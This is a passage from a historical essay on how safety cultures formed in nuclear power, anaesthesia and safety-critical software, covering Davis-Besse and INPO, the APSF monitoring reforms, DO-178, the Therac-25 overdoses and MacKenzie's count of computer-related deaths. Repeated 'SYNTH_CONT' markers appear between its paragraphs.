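In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck in 1977, found that corrosion had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. Nobody was hurt. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) ranks Davis-Besse among the two worst failures of safety culture at American plants in two decades. INPO had inspected the plant regularly, yet the plant's managers had let the damage continue. INPO called the case a defining moment for the industry and told every plant to discuss it with its managers and investigate any condition staff could not readily explain.

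Residents near a nuclear plant cannot look up its INPO grade, and this secrecy makes such failures harder for outsiders to judge. INPO argues that staff speak frankly because their words stay private, but the American Alpine Club published its accident reports. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. INPO does tell the NRC about serious problems, so the arrangement still depends on a strong regulator.

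This arrangement is now under some strain. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join, and an adviser to one, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Most of the many companies now exploring new reactors have never built one. The NRC planned to reduce inspections, which its chairman justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Place warned that an accident at a newcomer would still endanger everyone.

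### What took the place of deaths

The biologists acted because an accident was plausible. They could do so because they had little to lose from a short delay and their funder could enforce the rules. Nuclear operators had also imagined accidents and built containment against them, but this did not lead them to check one another's plants. A stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 did not change that, since it cost the industry little and attracted little attention. Eighteen months later, much the same failure destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island and frightened the country. The threat to their business, rather than any deaths, persuaded the operators to let competitors inspect their plants.

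## Anaesthesia, 1848 to today: a century of scattered deaths, then rapid reform

Anaesthetists had deaths to learn from almost immediately. William Morton demonstrated ether in Boston in 1846. Fifteen months later, in 1848, Hannah Greener, a 15-year-old English girl, died within minutes of inhaling chloroform to have a toenail removed. Yet American anaesthetists did not adopt a national standard for monitoring patients until 1986. That 138-year delay suggests that deaths alone are not enough to produce a strong safety culture.

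### Counting the chloroform deaths

According to the US Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 1999), Greener's doctor had no monitor except perhaps a finger on her pulse. He knew little about how chloroform worked or how to revive her. John Snow, the first real specialist in anaesthesia, thought the drug had acted directly on her heart, and described the need to measure a patient's pulse and breathing. Ellison Pierce noted in *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology* (1986) that doctors were still debating how closely to monitor patients.

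Most surgeons in London were not worried about deaths from chloroform. In 1867 a visitor, Dr Andrews, asked them how often it killed people. In his letter in *Ratio of Deaths from Chloroform*, he complained of their "comfortable delusion" that the risk was hardly worth considering. One told him that chloroform was safer than riding in a railway carriage. Others relied on a handbook that put the risk at one death in 17,000.

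Some doctors did look for better figures. *The Relative Dangers of Anæsthesia by Chloroform and Ether* draws on 209,893 cases, mostly collected by visiting hospitals in person, and excludes any report that gave deaths without the number of anaesthetics. The *Report of the Collective Investigation Committee on Anæsthesia*, presented to a German surgical congress in 1895, counted 17 deaths in 32,723 uses of chloroform in a single year. That rate, one in 1,924, was nearly nine times the rate in the London handbook.

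British journals mostly counted deaths without knowing how many anaesthetics doctors had given. Jacob, in *The Chloroform Death-Bill for Twelve Months*, listed 25 deaths in 1881, mostly during very simple operations. Three of the patients were having wounded fingers or toes dressed, and one was a child having a splint fitted. He suspected many more deaths that it was "convenient and possible to say nothing about". In 1892 *Anæsthetics* reported 72 British deaths in five years, 65 of them from chloroform. Three years later Richardson, in *Administration of Anæsthetics*, counted 48 deaths in one year and predicted a public inquiry. The totals differ so much that they probably reflect reporting as much as risk. In 1898 *Deaths from Anæsthetics* still relied on newspaper reports of inquests to count deaths.

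The deaths did have one effect, which was a shift to ether. By 1876, Jacob wrote, it had replaced chloroform for most patients in nearly all the great surgical centres. But the argument over which drug to give went on for decades, and some doctors used chloroform until the middle of the twentieth century. The argument drew attention away from how doctors gave the drugs.

The first very large modern study, Beecher and Todd's *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery* (1954), examined 7,977 deaths among 599,548 patients who had anaesthetics at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. About one patient in 75 died, and one in 95 died of the disease that had brought them to hospital. The remaining deaths, roughly one patient in 360, had other causes, including mistakes by surgeons and anaesthetists.

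Beecher and Todd's survey of deaths led them to suspect that curare, a drug that relaxes the muscles, was itself toxic, and their colleagues objected furiously. Anaesthetists later realised that the danger came from failing to reverse the drug's effects afterwards, which could leave patients too weak to breathe.

### Why thousands of deaths a year changed so little

Phillips, Frazier and colleagues (1960), in *The Baltimore Anesthesia Study Committee*, reviewed 1,024 deaths after surgery and judged anaesthesia the main cause of 6.3% and a contributing cause of another 12.9%. They put the death rate at 4 per 10,000 operations. By the 1980s Americans were having about 20 million anaesthetics a year, and Pierce estimated that these directly caused 2,000 to 5,000 deaths. Even the lower figure is more than six times the number of deaths in American coal mines in 1968, the year of the Farmington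 disaster.

But the patients died one at a time, in thousands of different hospitals. Most were already ill and having surgery, so there was usually another possible explanation. When a patient died on the operating table in the 1950s, the family heard only that the patient could not tolerate the anaesthetic (Eichhorn and Cooper, 2011, *A Tribute to Ellison C. (Jeep) Pierce, Jr., MD*). That explanation attributed the death to the patient's body and identified nothing the anaesthetist could do differently.

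The other common explanation was that one doctor had been careless. This was often partly true, but it let everyone else carry on as before. Pierce also pointed out that serious accidents are rare for any single anaesthetist or hospital, so staff and administrators lose interest in them.

Pierce himself stayed interested in anaesthesia accidents. In 1962, when he was a junior member of staff in Boston, a senior colleague told him to lecture on them, and he kept collecting cases afterwards. In one, a friend's 18-year-old daughter died during dental surgery because the anaesthetist had put her breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe and nobody noticed in time. Pierce kept hearing of the same mistake from all over the country. He could see a pattern because he had a file of other people's accidents, which hardly any other anaesthetist had.

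### Cooper's incident studies

Jeffrey Cooper was an engineer at Massachusetts General Hospital. He recalls in *The APSF* (Cooper, 2007) that, as an outsider to medicine, he had never learned to take the usual habits of the operating theatre for granted. In the 1970s he and his colleagues borrowed the critical-incident technique from aviation. They asked anaesthetists to describe preventable mistakes and equipment failures, including those that had done no harm, and then looked for patterns.

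They published the first results in *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (1978). In 47 interviews, staff and trainee anaesthetists at one teaching hospital described 359 preventable incidents. Human error played a part in 82% of them and outright equipment failure accounted for 14%. The three most frequent kinds were:

- the breathing circuit, the tubing that carries gas to and from the patient, came apart;
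- someone changed the flow of a gas by accident;
- someone picked up the wrong syringe.

The researchers found that poorly designed equipment had contributed to many of the human errors, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that anaesthetists only needed to be more careful. If an anaesthetist turns the wrong knob because the manufacturer put two similar knobs side by side, both have made a mistake. Haste, distraction, poor communication and unfamiliar machines were also common factors.

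Earlier researchers had started with deaths and worked backwards to their causes, but Cooper's group studied how mistakes happened, whether or not they hurt anyone. *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies* credits the work with giving anaesthetists their first useful view of their own practice.

Cooper, Newbower and Kitz extended the method to four hospitals, including Pierce's, in *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (1984). They interviewed 139 anaesthetists, trainees and nurse-anaesthetists and collected accounts of 1,089 incidents. They also suggested sorting incidents by what would have prevented them rather than by how badly they ended. For example, a loose tube and an empty oxygen cylinder have different causes, but one alarm that measures the oxygen reaching the patient might catch both.

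### What two deaths a year can teach a hospital

Cooper's method was so useful because anaesthetic deaths are rare at any one hospital and their number varies by chance from year to year. If anaesthesia kills one patient in 10,000, a large hospital that gives 20,000 anaesthetics a year should expect two deaths a year. By chance alone, it will have none in about one year out of seven, and four or more just as often. An anaesthetist there who treats 1,000 patients a year will see, on average, one such death a decade.

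Suppose the hospital introduces a precaution that halves the risk, from an average of two deaths a year to one. The annual count varies so much that the hospital would need roughly 12 years of figures from before the change and 12 from after it to be reasonably sure of the improvement. By then, most of the staff and equipment would have changed too.

Learning what causes the deaths is even harder. If disconnected tubes cause a tenth of them, the hospital will see one such death every five years. If disconnected tubes also make up a tenth of incidents, a collection of 359 will contain about 36. That is enough to notice that the tubes tend to come apart at the same joint, or when the surgeon moves the patient's head. Cooper's group didn't have to wait for more deaths, because it gathered its incidents in 47 conversations.

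However, the most frequent mistakes are not always the ones that kill. The accident that most troubled Pierce, putting the tube into the oesophagus, does not appear by name among the ten most frequent incidents in the 1978 study. A faulty laryngoscope, the instrument for looking into the throat, ranks sixth but is usually just a nuisance. The anaesthetists were also relying on memory, and nobody knows how many incidents they had forgotten or never noticed. Later experiments on how people judge near misses found that these do not necessarily make people more careful.

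Anaesthetists therefore needed to study serious injuries as well, and insurers had the best records of them because they covered many hospitals. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), the specialty's professional body, began the Closed Claims Study, using several insurers' files on settled malpractice cases. By 1990 the researchers had found that breathing problems caused about a third of the injuries, more than any other kind of accident, and they judged that better monitoring would have prevented most of the injuries from breathing problems.

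### Why anaesthetists acted in the 1980s

Pierce wrote in 1986 that experts in America and abroad agreed anaesthesia deaths had declined significantly in recent years. But the deaths had become much more expensive. Stoelting writes in *APSF History* that anaesthetists made up 3% of American doctors and accounted for 3% of malpractice claims but 12% of the money insurers paid out. The average anaesthesia claim therefore cost about four times as much as the average for all doctors, largely because the patients had died or suffered brain damage.

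Insurers raised their premiums steeply, so even anaesthetists who had never lost a patient were paying for the scattered deaths. Anaesthetists also feared they might not be able to buy cover at all. Gaba (2000), in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care*, says this crisis galvanised the whole profession, including ordinary clinicians.

The public heard about the problem on 22 April 1982, when the ABC programme *20/20* broadcast "The Deep Sleep". The presenter said that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage that year. The programme described a New York hospital where two people covered five operating theatres. When asked how they managed, a spokesperson said they "run quickly and pray a lot". The programme also described a patient who was in a coma because an anaesthetist had turned off the oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide at the end of an operation.

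Cooper recalls that many patients who arrived for surgery the day after the programme asked whether the anaesthetist would use an oxygen analyser. In most cases the answer was probably no. Pierce, who was the ASA's first vice president at the time, calls the programme a watershed in *Looking Back* (2007). He decided to set up a committee on patient safety and risk management.

Anaesthetists could also buy much better equipment than ten years earlier. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries. A capnometer measures carbon dioxide in the gas a patient breathes out. Since the stomach produces very little carbon dioxide, a capnometer can reveal a breathing tube in the oesophagus within one breath. An oximeter can take several minutes, because a patient who has been breathing extra oxygen has a reserve to use up first.

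Pierce cited an estimate that the recommended monitors, over their useful life, cost about $7 per patient. If anaesthesia killed one patient in 10,000 and the monitors prevented only half of those deaths, each life saved would cost about $140,000. Hospitals and anaesthetists were losing multimillion-dollar lawsuits over patients who had gone short of oxygen. On these assumptions, the monitors would be worth buying on financial grounds alone.

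Anaesthetists could have responded by lobbying for laws to limit lawsuits, which would have reduced their premiums without making anaesthesia safer. KevinMD's *The most feared medical specialty* (2015) presents Pierce as facing a choice between legal reform and safety, and Eichhorn and Cooper write that he put protecting patients first and doctors second, at some political risk. Pierce's own article draws a less stark contrast. He did not wait for legal reform before working on safety, but he had not given up on it either. He wrote that eliminating accidents was "as important as" changing the law, and he complained that anaesthetists' careful reviews of accidents probably encouraged more lawsuits.

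*The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) describes a crisis of safety and a crisis of insurance. The insurance crisis better explains the timing of the response, because the safety crisis was well over a century old, but it does not explain the form the response took. Cooper had begun his research years before the broadcast, and Pierce had been collecting accidents since 1962, so when their colleagues became frightened, there was already an explanation for the accidents and a leader who believed it. The new monitors were then a practical measure they could buy.

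Reform still depended on deaths, since nobody would have sued over a tube that someone reconnected in time. But patients had been dying for well over a century, and their deaths led to reform only after the courts had made them expensive and Cooper's group had shown how to study them. Similarly, American nuclear operators began inspecting one another when an accident threatened their business.

### The Harvard standards and the safety foundation

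In 1984 Pierce, Cooper and Richard Kitz, who headed Cooper's department, invited about 50 people to Boston for a symposium on preventable deaths and injuries. Cecil Gray, a British professor, had suggested the idea after hearing Kitz lecture in England on the incident studies. Delegates from five countries argued loudly, especially over monitoring equipment. Pierce considered attaching a safety society to an international body such as the World Health Organization, but decided that such disagreements would prevent it from acting.

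Pierce proposed an independent American foundation instead. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation began work in October 1985 with the aim that "no patient shall be harmed by anesthesia". Eichhorn (2010) explains in *The APSF at 25* that Pierce wanted it outside the ASA so that it could act quickly and discuss accidents openly. Its board included nurse-anaesthetists, equipment makers, insurers and regulators as well as doctors. The head of Harvard's liability insurer sat on the executive committee.

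So did the heads of two equipment companies, Ohmeda and Puritan Bennett. Ohmeda and a foundation linked to Puritan Bennett each matched the ASA's first contribution of $100,000. The new body then campaigned for hospitals to buy more monitors. This was a clear conflict of interest, although it doesn't mean the monitors were a bad idea. As a sensible precaution against fooling themselves, the founders asked Arthur Keats, who doubted that anyone could do credible research on patient safety, to set up the system for judging grant applications.

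The foundation sent its first newsletter to 45,000 people in March 1986. One of its first four grants went to David Gaba at Stanford University, who was using realistic simulations to study how anaesthetists solve problems. Simulation lets people practise for emergencies they may meet only once in a career. An ambitious national safety symposium failed because almost nobody signed up.

The foundation chose not to set standards itself. Harvard's hospitals had already done so in 1985, after a committee under John Eichhorn studied their accidents. According to Gaba, the basic requirements of the Harvard standards and the national ones that followed included:

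- a qualified anaesthetist stays with the patient throughout;
- an electrocardiogram monitors the patient's heart;
- the anaesthetist checks that the patient is breathing or that the ventilator is working.

The first of these rules is expensive for a hospital that has two people covering five theatres, even though the rules sound almost too obvious to write down. Stoelting says the aim was to turn particular habits into institutional rules, so that an anaesthetist would notice trouble in time to correct it.

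The ASA adopted an expanded version as a national standard in 1986. It later required pulse oximetry, and then capnography during general anaesthesia, after a study funded by the foundation showed that the two monitors worked best together. *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation* (Eichhorn, 2025) describes the 1986 rules as the first formal mandatory standards for monitoring during surgery, while Gaba calls them voluntary. Both descriptions make sense, because the ASA was a professional society rather than a regulator, but its rules became the accepted standard of care. An anaesthetist who ignored them would have had a hard time defending a lawsuit, so the courts, which had helped to cause the crisis, also helped to enforce the rules.

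Manufacturers also changed their machines. New gas controls stopped anaesthetists from accidentally shutting off the oxygen, the mistake *20/20* had shown. Differently shaped connectors made it impossible to attach a gas hose or cylinder in the wrong place. As with Kletz's inherent safety, these changes worked even when the anaesthetist was tired.

### How far the death rate fell

Eichhorn and Stoelting both say the reforms cut deaths and catastrophic injuries 10- to 20-fold among healthy patients having routine anaesthetics. The Institute of Medicine reported a larger improvement in *To Err Is Human*, its influential 1999 report on medical errors. It said the death rate had fallen from 2 per 10,000 anaesthetics in the 1980s to about 1 per 200,000 or 300,000, which would be a 40- to 60-fold drop.

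Lagasse (2002) challenged this account in *Anesthesia safety*. He reviewed studies of anaesthesia deaths published since 1966 and found no convincing evidence of a decline in recent decades. The studies' results ranged from one death in about 1,400 anaesthetics to one in about 86,000 because they counted deaths differently. Some included only deaths in the operating theatre, while others followed patients for 30 days.

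Lagasse also analysed his own data on 184,472 anaesthetics from two hospital networks, where colleagues reviewed every death that occurred within two days of a procedure. His figures depend heavily on the definition used. "Healthy" here includes people with mild illnesses, and Lagasse had to estimate how many patients were healthy in this sense.

| What counts as a death from anaesthesia | Deaths | Rate |
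|---|---|---|
| Any death within two days | 347 | 1 in 532 |
| An anaesthetist's error contributed | 14 | 1 in 13,000 |
| An error contributed, healthy patients only | 3 | 1 in 42,000 |
| An error was a major contributor | 4 | 1 in 46,000 |
| An error was a major contributor, healthy patients only | 1 | 1 in 127,000 |

The same hospitals could therefore report one death in 13,000 or one in 127,000. Comparing an old figure of the first kind with a new figure of the second would show a tenfold improvement even if nothing had changed. Lagasse thought the Institute of Medicine had done something like this. Its figure of one in 200,000 appears to come from a study that counted only those deaths among healthier patients that were due entirely to anaesthesia.

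Other figures from the period support his suspicion. In a letter published by the APSF, a Dr Zeitlin cited a review of Harvard's records from before and after the monitoring standards, which found 0.05 deaths caused by anaesthesia per 10,000, or one in 200,000. If the rate was that low over a period that included years before the standards, the standards cannot have brought it down to that level from 2 per 10,000, at least at Harvard.

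Cooper and Gaba replied to Lagasse the same year in an editorial called *No myth*. Its title defends anaesthesia as a model for addressing patient safety. That claim is about how the specialty works and could be true whatever had happened to the death rate. Both men were more cautious about the figures than the foundation was in its slogans. Gaba had written in 2000 that the overall reduction in harm might be smaller than the supposed fall in deaths among healthy patients. Cooper and Eichhorn conceded in 2011 that people could and did debate the exact statistics.

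Later research makes a real decline look very likely. *Adult perioperative cardiac arrest* cites a review of 87 studies covering more than 21 million operations between 1955 and 2008. The review found that the anaesthesia death rate had fallen significantly in rich countries, even though patients had become older and sicker.

Evidence on emergency surgery is more mixed. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery* combined 35 studies and found that deaths from any cause during or soon after emergency operations fell from 227 per 10,000 before 2000 to 46 afterwards. Deaths within 30 days fell only from 346 to 292 per 10,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

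The American reforms also probably did not cause most of the long-term improvement. In New South Wales, a committee had investigated deaths under anaesthesia since 1960, and the law protected the evidence doctors gave it. The death rate there fell from about 2 per 10,000 in the 1960s to about 0.4 by the early 1980s, before Harvard had written its standards. In Australia as a whole, the rate has since roughly halved again. Better drugs, machines and training must explain much of the earlier fall. The Australian committee may have helped too, and if so, a field can learn from deaths when someone collects reports of them from a whole state and doctors can speak freely.

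Stoelting says that by the mid-1990s, anaesthetists' share of malpractice payouts was no longer out of proportion to their numbers. AORN (2005) reported that their annual premiums had dropped by more than $10,000. Insurers lose money if they misjudge risk, so they had good reason not to lower premiums unless safety had improved. But premiums also depend on courts and legislatures, and only three of the 14 deaths in Lagasse's hospitals led to any legal action.

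### Precautions that no trial could prove

Gaba admitted that no study had been large enough to prove that pulse oximetry, capnography or electrocardiograms improved patients' outcomes. If one patient in 10,000 dies and a monitor halves that risk, a conventional trial would need nearly a million patients to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In 1993, Moller and colleagues published a very large randomised trial of pulse oximetry, with 20,802 patients. At that death rate, they could have expected about two deaths.

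The foundation therefore reversed the usual burden of proof. When there is no good evidence, it assumes the policy that looks safer is right, and anyone who wants to do less must show that doing less is equally safe. For example, it argued that a doctor's office offering surgery should meet the same standards for equipment, staff and emergency support as a hospital. Stoelting adds that insisting on proof can delay useful technology.

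This approach suits cheap precautions against rare disasters, such as a $7 monitor, but it is less convincing when the precaution is expensive or has its own risks. Pierce warned in 1986 that anaesthetists tend to ignore alarms when several separate devices keep going off, and that attaching more devices can cause leaks in the breathing circuit. If a rule always favours the option that looks safer, someone has to check that the option is safer, and studying near misses is one of the few practical ways to do that.

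### Lapses since the reforms

Anaesthetists show the second sign of maturity, because they report and study mistakes that did no harm. They have been less consistent about following rules under pressure. In 2000, 14 years after the national standard, Gaba described reliable accounts of anaesthetists, even in reputable hospitals, leaving anaesthetised, paralysed patients alone in the theatre on ventilators. Clinicians still worked while ill or exhausted. Patients still occasionally died because a breathing tube was in the oesophagus, even with modern monitors attached.

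In 2025 Eichhorn reviewed every issue of the foundation's newsletter and found the same worries recurring for decades. They included tired anaesthetists, pressure to get through more operations, and people reading during surgery, which was the subject of many letters for years. When the foundation ranked its priorities in 2021, it put a culture of safety, inclusion and diversity first.

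## Software that can kill, 1968 to today: medical devices, aircraft and the fear of failure

Programmers began predicting fatal failures about ten years before anyone reliably recorded one, whereas anaesthetists agreed on common precautions only after more than a century of deaths. In October 1968 NATO's science committee brought more than 50 computer specialists from 11 countries to Garmisch, in Germany, to discuss why large programs so often arrived late, cost too much and failed to do what their makers had promised. The organisers called the subject "software engineering", a deliberately provocative phrase because it implied that programmers lacked the theory and discipline of other engineers.

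### The warnings at Garmisch

*Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) records the discussions largely in the participants' own words. Edward David and Alexander Fraser warned that a malfunction could be "a matter of life and death" for individuals, for vehicles carrying hundreds of people and ultimately for nations. Brian Randell asked whether any existing system was good enough for people's lives to depend on it second by second. He was thinking of automated air traffic control, which European governments badly wanted.

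Another speaker, Graham, said that programmers worked the way the Wright brothers had, building the whole thing, pushing it off a cliff, letting it crash and starting again. This is a fair description of learning from recoverable failures, but nobody could use the method with passengers on board.

Some of the others thought the gloom was excessive. John Buxton pointed out that 99% of computers worked tolerably well, and Kolence disliked the word "crisis" because there was no crisis in payroll and sorting programs. The historian Hellige (2006) later called the conference's account of a software crisis "greatly exaggerated" and observed that it came with ready-made remedies. People proposing remedies have a reason to make the problem sound serious.

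The warnings probably came before the deaths. In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found no well-documented case of a computer-related accidental death before 1978. But Graham also told the conference, without naming the aircraft, that as he understood it, uncritical belief in a computer's results had contributed to a faulty aircraft design and several serious crashes. If he was right, misplaced trust in computers had already killed people, although those computers were on the ground.

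### How DO-178 matches effort to harm

In the late 1970s aircraft makers began replacing dials and mechanical linkages with digital systems. In 1982 RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a standard for the new software, called DO-178 in its American version. Rapita Systems' *The Evolution of DO 178 and ED-12 Standards* (2026) gives the switch to digital systems as the motive and does not mention an accident. Rapita sells tools for meeting the standard, so it has an interest in a flattering history, but the dates are consistent with its account.

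The 1982 version of DO-178 mostly prescribed documents and tests. A revision later that decade varied the work according to how critical the software was, as Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains, and this idea made the standard influential. A complete rewrite followed in 1992. Engineers now set the software's criticality level by asking what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed in the worst believable way, which Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, calls its "worst credible failure condition".

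| Level | Worst effect of a failure | How thoroughly tests must exercise the program |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: the aircraft cannot continue to fly and land safely | Every condition in every decision, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Every statement |
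| D | Minor: a slight nuisance to the crew | Only the overall requirements |
| E | None | No requirement |

The extra testing at level A can catch errors that level B testing misses. Suppose a program should allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground *and* the pilot has pulled the lever, but the programmer typed "or" by mistake. A team working to level B could run one test with both conditions true and one with both false. The faulty program would pass, since "and" and "or" give the same results in those two cases. At level A the team must also show that each condition can change the result while the other stays the same. That requires a test with the lever pulled and the wheels in the air, which would reveal that the faulty program allows reverse thrust in flight.

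Level A also requires more checks by someone other than the person who did the work. A company can satisfy the FAA, the American aviation regulator, in another way, because the agency's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178 as one acceptable method. A company that chooses DO-178 must follow it in full.

### Whether the standard came before the first crash

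People in the industry can reasonably say that they wrote DO-178 before software had caused an airliner to crash. MacKenzie's list of computer-related deaths includes one earlier airliner crash, in 1979, when a sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica and 257 people died. Somebody had changed the route in the plane's navigation system, and nobody had told the crew. The computer followed the route it had been given, so the failure was in communication, not in the program. MacKenzie lists no airliner crash up to the end of 1992 under software error.

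The nearest candidate came in 1995, 13 years after the standard, when an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, hit a mountain and 159 people died. The crew had typed "R", expecting the flight-management system to steer towards a nearby radio beacon called Rozo. The system chose one near Bogotá instead, though it did not malfunction in the ordinary sense. A jury held a supplier of the system 17% responsible, according to Baseline.

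The claim therefore holds for software faults, as far as the records go. But aviation was already an old and well-regulated field, and its engineers had learned from thousands of deaths that had nothing to do with computers. Even the safety target for the new systems came from earlier crashes. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flying hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 system failures that could destroy it, so they set a limit for each of one occurrence in a billion hours.

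### A billion hours of testing

No one can show by testing that software meets that target of one failure per billion hours. One computer would have to run for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Even if it never failed in that time, the evidence would be weak, because software that exactly met the target would fail only once, on average. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no worse than the target, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than three centuries to fly the first billion hours.

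In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA reported that they had looked for a way to measure the reliability of such software and had not found one.

- Testing several copies at once divides the time, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.
- Engineers can fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that they would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.
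- Several teams can write the same program separately and let the versions vote. This works only if the teams make different mistakes, and experiments had given reasons to doubt that they do.

DO-178 governs how a company writes its software, because nobody can measure how rarely the software will fail. This also makes the standard hard to evaluate. A good record over millions of flights would be consistent with excellent software, but also with software that fails a hundred times as often as the target allows.

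### The Therac-25

Medical device makers had no equivalent of DO-178 in the early 1980s. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of them (Feitelson, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). No government officially investigated the accidents, so much about how AECL developed the software remains unknown (Leveson, *Medical Devices*).

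The machine treated tumours near the skin with a weak beam of electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired a much stronger beam at a tungsten target to produce X-rays, which a metal filter then evened out. This mode needed about 100 times the beam current because the filter absorbed so much of the radiation. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it would hit the patient directly.

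The software allowed exactly that, through a fault of timing:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons.
2. The machine began setting its magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor back up the screen and typed "e".
4. The software looked for corrections only while it set the first magnet, so it missed this one. Another part of the program did register the change and moved the target and filter away.
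5. The screen showed electron treatment, and the beam came on at the strength for X-rays.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first. A slow typist would never have triggered it, so the danger grew as operators became more skilled and typed faster.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. AECL left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, its first safety analysis then excluded the software. The Therac-20 turned out to have the same programming fault. Students practising on one at the University of Chicago kept blowing its fuses, but nobody was hurt.

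### What AECL told the hospitals

The first patient, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether that was possible, the company said it was not. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, its engineers could not reproduce the fault, but they blamed a switch, redesigned that part of the machine and announced that it was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a third injured patient, AECL replied that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the damage.

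In March 1986 a machine in Tyler, Texas, stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", a message the manual did not explain. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. AECL's engineers found nothing wrong and suggested that the patient had received an electric shock. The hospital put the machine back into service, and within days a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, repeating her typing until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will.

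AECL's first remedy was to tell hospitals to remove the key that moved the cursor up and cover the contact with tape. In January 1987 another patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different fault, a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the software skip a safety check. AECL added an independent hardware device to shut off the beam only after that overdose.

The hospitals had reported what happened, and some of their staff investigated very persistently, but the manufacturer mishandled the reports and no one could see all of them. At the time, American law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries from medical devices. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990. An international standard published in 2006 grades medical software by the injury it could cause, much as DO-178 does for aircraft software.

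Meanwhile, Baseline lists five cancer patients in Panama who died after overdoses in 2001. Hospital staff had found a way to enter more shielding blocks than their treatment-planning program allowed, and the program calculated the wrong doses without warning them. As in Tyler fifteen years earlier, staff trusted the computer's answer without an independent check.

### MacKenzie's count of the dead

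In 1994 MacKenzie published an attempt to count every computer-related accidental death worldwide through 1992. He worked mainly from a newsletter in which the computer scientist Peter Neumann had collected reports of failures since 1976, and looked for an official inquiry into each case. He found about 1,100 deaths.

| Main cause | Deaths | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction between people and computers | 988, plus "tens" of cancer patients who received too little radiation | An American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 (290) |
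| Physical causes, mostly radio interference | 48 | Crashes of American military helicopters (22, disputed) |
| Software error | 30 | A Patriot battery failed to fire at an Iraqi missile in 1991 (28) |
| Unclear | 9 | |

Software errors caused 30 deaths, just under 3% of the total. Of these, 28 were American soldiers at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and only two were Therac-25 patients. MacKenzie left out Therac-25 patients whose cancer would have killed them anyway.

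The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so the computer stored it with an error of about one part in a million. A programmer had improved the conversion in some parts of the program but missed one place, so different parts used slightly different times. After 100 hours of continuous running, the difference had grown to about a third of a second. A Scud missile travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky.

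The army had already warned Patriot crews that "very long run times" could cause trouble, but it didn't say how long that was. Officials assumed nobody would run a battery for so long. Restarting the computer took about a minute and would have fixed the problem. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

MacKenzie put his total at 1,100 deaths, plus or minus 1,000. Stricter definitions would remove most of them, while fuller records might double the total. Three disasters account for three-quarters of the deaths. He suspected that he had missed many factory workers killed by automated machinery, since newspapers rarely report such deaths. Software faults may also be undercounted because, unlike a snapped cable, they leave no physical trace in the wreckage.

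The 3% figure also depends on a narrow definition of a software fault. In 1992 an Airbus flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but had selected 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed both as two digits. MacKenzie reasonably counts this as a problem of interaction, but the display was also a design choice, and Airbus later changed it to show four digits for the rate of descent. Leveson and Turner note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes about what the software should do, not in the code.

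No later count comparable to MacKenzie's seems to exist. Neumann (2015) admitted in *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* that his index had become too laborious to keep fully up to date.

### Why the predicted disasters did not happen

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), the Oxford computer scientist Tony Hoare found the low number of deaths from software puzzling. Professional programs contained between one and ten errors per thousand lines, and any one of them could in principle crash the whole system. Hoare and others had argued that only mathematical proof could make large programs safe. Hardly anyone had used it, yet programs of tens of millions of lines were running telephone exchanges. Hoare cited MacKenzie's figures but misremembered them as several thousand deaths, with "ten or so" from software.

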